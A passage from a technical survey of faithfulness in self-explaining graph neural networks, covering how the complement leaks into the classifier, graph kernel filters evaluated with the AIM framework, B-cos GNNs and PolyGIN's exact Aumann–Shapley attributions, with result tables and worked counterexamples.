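In 2023, Christiansen and colleagues measured the faithfulness of self-explaining GNNs and found that the same design could do well on one dataset and badly on another. One version of PIGNN had an unfaithfulness score of 0.07 on BBBP, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier, but 0.50 on BA-2motifs. It was more accurate on BA-2motifs (100% against 86%), so the poor score there did not come from a failure to learn the task.

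Results also varied between training runs. For the other version of PIGNN on MUTAG, Fid− averaged 0.40 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.30. Part of this spread may come from the small test set, which has about 19 molecules.

Christiansen and colleagues suggested that networks like ProtGNN and PIGNN might be faithful to their prototypes but become unfaithful when they translate a prototype into a subgraph of the input. They left the causes of unfaithfulness in other designs to later work. Their tests used plain deletion, so distribution shift may also have affected the scores.

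### How the complement reaches the classifier

Azzolin and colleagues later identified four ways in which information from the complement can reach the classifier, and a change to the architecture that blocks each one:

- Soft scores: an edge with a score of 0.1 still carries a tenth of its message. Hard scores set irrelevant edges to exactly zero.
- Pooling over all nodes: nodes outside the explanation still enter the graph's representation. Restricted pooling leaves them out or scales each node by its average importance.
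- Latent features: the classifier may receive node lists that the extractor has already mixed with information from the neighbours. The remedy is to give it the original features.
- Non-local aggregation: some networks add a virtual node joined to all the others, through which any two nodes can exchange information. The remedy is to pass messages only between neighbours.

The three self-explaining designs they tested (GISST, GSAT and RAGE) lacked both hard scores and restricted pooling. They added the missing features to these designs and to three networks meant to generalise to unfamiliar graphs, and trained each version five times. The table gives selected results before and after each change, on scales from 0 to 100. Faithfulness is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity. CMNIST contains coloured digits turned into graphs, and LBAPcore contains molecules. They tested LECI and CIGA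 on graphs unlike those in the training data.

| Change | Network and dataset | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard scores | RAGE, BBBP | 82 → 84 | 33 → 46 |
| Hard scores | GSAT, Motif2 | 92 → 53 | 61 → 24 |
| Restricted pooling | GSAT, Motif-Size | 90 → 90 | 60 → 65 |
| Restricted pooling | LECI, CMNIST | 26 → 58 | 48 → 58 |
| Original features | CIGA, Motif2 | 46 → 53 | 38 → 49 |
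| Original features | CIGA, LBAPcore | 69 → 49 | 33 → 3 |
| Local aggregation | LECI, CMNIST | 26 → 46 | 48 → 57 |
| Local aggregation | LECI, LBAPcore | 71 → 69 | 43 → 31 |

Restricted pooling was the most reliable change. Excluding LBAPcore and SST2 (sentences as graphs), it raised faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases and lowered it in one, although several of the gains were within the variation between runs. Hard scores helped RAGE on all four of its datasets but severely disrupted GSAT's training on two. Azzolin and colleagues point out that gradient-based training works poorly with exact zeros.

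Changes often did harm on LBAPcore and SST2, where explanations tended to give nearly equal scores across the whole graph. An ordinary GIN was about as accurate on these datasets as the specialised networks, so there may be no small subgraph for a network to focus on. If so, forcing the classifier to depend on the explanation can discard useful information.

Accuracy can also fall because a change works as intended. With restricted pooling, GSAT's accuracy on unfamiliar Motif2 graphs fell from 75 to 59. Its explanations overlapped little with the motif, so the original network may have reached its higher accuracy partly through leaked information. But GSAT's faithfulness rose by only two points with restricted pooling, which is too little to confirm this.

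Leaks also affect how well a network generalises. If an extractor finds exactly the right motif but the classifier still receives information from the background, a new kind of background can change the prediction. Across three such networks and three datasets, a measure combining faithfulness with the explanation's stability across settings correlated at −0.83 with the gap in correct-class probability between familiar and unfamiliar graphs.

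Blocking all four paths does not guarantee faithfulness. The extractor takes the whole graph as input, so changing the complement can make it select a different subgraph, which can change the prediction.

In PXGL-GNN, λ is never exactly zero, so it works like a soft score. It also does not limit a branch's contribution, since a larger output can offset a small weight. Hard weights would at least show which branches a network does not use, but the results for GSAT suggest they might be difficult to train.

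### Graph kernel networks and their filters

Graph kernel networks learn their patterns instead of weighting pattern families chosen in advance. Each pattern, called a filter, is a small graph whose edges and node features are trainable. The network compares the neighbourhood of each input node with every filter and combines the results into one response per filter. A classifier then predicts from these responses. Because the filters can be drawn as graphs, they look like ready-made explanations of what the network has learned.

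The random walk kernel, a common way to compare two graphs, counts the walks they share. If all nodes have the same features, the number of shared one-step walks is the product of the two graphs' one-step walk counts. A triangle has six one-step walks (two directions along each edge) and a three-node path has four. A triangular filter therefore gives a response of 6 × 6 = 36 to a triangle and 6 × 4 = 24 to the path, while a path-shaped filter gives 24 to the triangle and 16 to the path. The triangular filter's response is always 1.5 times the path-shaped filter's, so the two filters provide the same information despite their different shapes. Longer walks and node features can distinguish the two filters, but a filter's shape alone does not show what it detects.

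Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, tested whether such networks use their filters. Their AIM framework has ten measures. Two compare explanations with known answers: one for the subgraphs that explain individual predictions, and one for the filters. Five test whether the subgraphs are sufficient, necessary, stable under changes to nodes or edges, and consistent between runs. The last three concern the filters:

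- Two measures randomly alter the filters' node features or edges and check how much the explanations of individual predictions change. If the filters matter, the explanations should change substantially.
- One measure calculates the correlation between different filters' responses across the dataset. A high correlation means that the filters are redundant.

To explain a prediction, the method first approximates Shapley values to estimate how much each filter's response contributed to the output. It then divides each filter's contribution among the nodes in proportion to their share of the response. If a filter contributes 0.6 and one node supplies a quarter of its response, that node gets 0.15 from the filter.

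Proszewska and Siddharth evaluated two graph kernel networks, KerGNN and GKNN, alongside ProtGNN, a GIN and a graph attention network. Explanations from KerGNN, GKNN and ProtGNN were inconsistent between runs, especially on real data. Altering the filters or prototypes often had little effect on the explanations, and many filters were redundant. Proszewska and Siddharth conclude that the networks may not use these patterns as effectively as intended. Altering the filters or prototypes resembles scrambling a model's weights and has the same limitation, which is that an explanation can stay the same because the explainer is insensitive, even if the filters matter to the prediction. Recording the change in the model's output as well would therefore be useful.

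Their revised network, xGKN, makes four changes to KerGNN:

- It counts only walks that start at the centre of a neighbourhood, which ties each response to one node.
- It normalises the node features, so that responses to different filters are easier to compare.
- It combines the nodes' responses with an entropy formula, which takes account of how they are spread over the nodes, instead of simply adding them up.
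- It uses as few classifier layers as possible, and only one in the experiments.

The table compares the two networks on graphs with known answers. Overlap is the Jaccard overlap between the nodes in the explanation and the nodes in the known answer. The filter score measures how closely the filters match known patterns, and 1 is best. BAMultiShapes graphs contain houses, wheels and grids.

| Dataset | Overlap: KerGNN | Overlap: xGKN | Filters: KerGNN | Filters: xGKN |
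|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| BAMultiShapes | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| MUTAG | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The revised network was also at least as accurate as KerGNN on all six datasets. On MUTAG, it scored 84.2% against KerGNN's 81.9%. Its explanations isolated necessary nodes better and responded more to changes in the filters.

Proszewska and Siddharth chose the cut-off for important nodes that gave the best overlap, so the overlap scores are somewhat inflated. The scores also depend on the explainer. On BA-2motifs, the overlap for xGKN was 0.50 with the explainer designed for these networks but only 0.16 with GNNExplainer. Someone who used only GNNExplainer, a general-purpose explainer, would have missed the improvement.

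### Contributions that add up exactly

Another approach is to design a network whose output divides exactly into contributions from the nodes. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, do this by replacing the usual layers with B-cos transforms. For an input list x and a learned list w of length 1, the output is

|cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · (w · x),

where cos(x, w) measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. With B = 1 the transform is linear, and larger values of B suppress inputs that point in a different direction from w. For any given input, the first factor is just a number, so the output is a weighted sum of the input's entries. If the network only adds up messages and uses these transforms throughout, the same is true of the whole prediction. Each node's contribution is its part of that sum.

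Groß and colleagues compared a B-cos GIN with three other ways of obtaining explanations, using graphs for which the correct explanation is known. The table shows how much the explanations from each approach overlap with the correct ones.

| Dataset | B-cos | GSAT | Integrated Gradients | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Molecules with two halogens on a benzene ring | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
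| Digits as graphs | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.34 |

The B-cos network produced an explanation in about a thousandth of a second, compared with about 0.3 seconds for GNNExplainer. It performed worse than an ordinary GIN on real molecules. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.72 on NCI1, compared with 0.80 for the GIN, and 0.73 on a dataset of HIV inhibitors, compared with 0.79. On the digits, the B-cos network did better than the ordinary one.

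Groß and colleagues acknowledge that overlap measures plausibility. They argue that faithfulness follows from the construction, since the contributions add up exactly to the output. But an atom's exact contribution can differ from its influence on the output. Suppose B = 2, w = (1, 0), and the features of two atoms, (3, 0) and (0, 4), add up to x = (3, 4). The cosine is 3/5, so the output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The second atom contributes exactly zero, yet removing it makes x = (3, 0), which raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. The second atom affects the output because it changes the factor by which the first atom's features are multiplied.

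*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* uses a different exact rule. Aumann–Shapley attribution, the basis of Integrated Gradients, moves the input in a straight line from a baseline x′ to its actual value x. The contribution of feature i is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) · (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line),

and the contributions add up to the difference in output between the two ends. For most networks, the average has to be approximated from many points on the line.

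The paper's network, PolyGIN, replaces ReLU with z + θz², where θ is learned. Every layer is then a polynomial, and each of the network's L blocks at most doubles the degree. The output therefore has degree at most 2ᴸ, and its gradient along the line has degree at most 2ᴸ − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule for choosing and weighting points, gives the exact average of such a polynomial from 2ᴸ⁻¹ points. The four-block networks in the experiments needed eight points, and the remaining error was at the level of rounding.

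PolyGIN's accuracy was within one percentage point of an ordinary GIN's on all five datasets, but it often needed longer training. On Mutagenicity, for example, it reached 80.98% against the GIN's 81.78%, and trained for 800 epochs instead of 100. The complete system also had better Fid+ and Fid− than the explainers compared with it. Those results evaluate the network and the attribution rule together, so they do not show how much exact averaging contributed.

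Contributions that add up exactly to the output can also differ from each feature's influence. For f = xy at x = 2 and y = 3, with a baseline of zero, each feature gets a contribution of 3, and the two add up to the output of 6. Setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 6, twice its contribution. Both numbers are correct, but the contribution is a share of the output, while the drop is the effect of removing the feature. The contributions also depend on the baseline. The experiments use a baseline with every feature set to zero, which for a molecule means atoms of no element. The guarantee applies to the raw class score, not the probability, and the paper notes that it does not ensure agreement with human explanations.

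The weighted sum in PXGL-GNN is also an exact decomposition and has the same limitation. In the earlier example, cycles contributed 0.6 to both graphs' totals but did not help tell the graphs apart.

The two exact designs divide the output among atoms and their features, so a ring's contribution is only the sum of its atoms' contributions. Two networks could give a ring the same total even if one responds to the closed ring and the other only to the number of carbon atoms. To tell them apart, the tester has to open the ring, keep its atoms and run the networks again.
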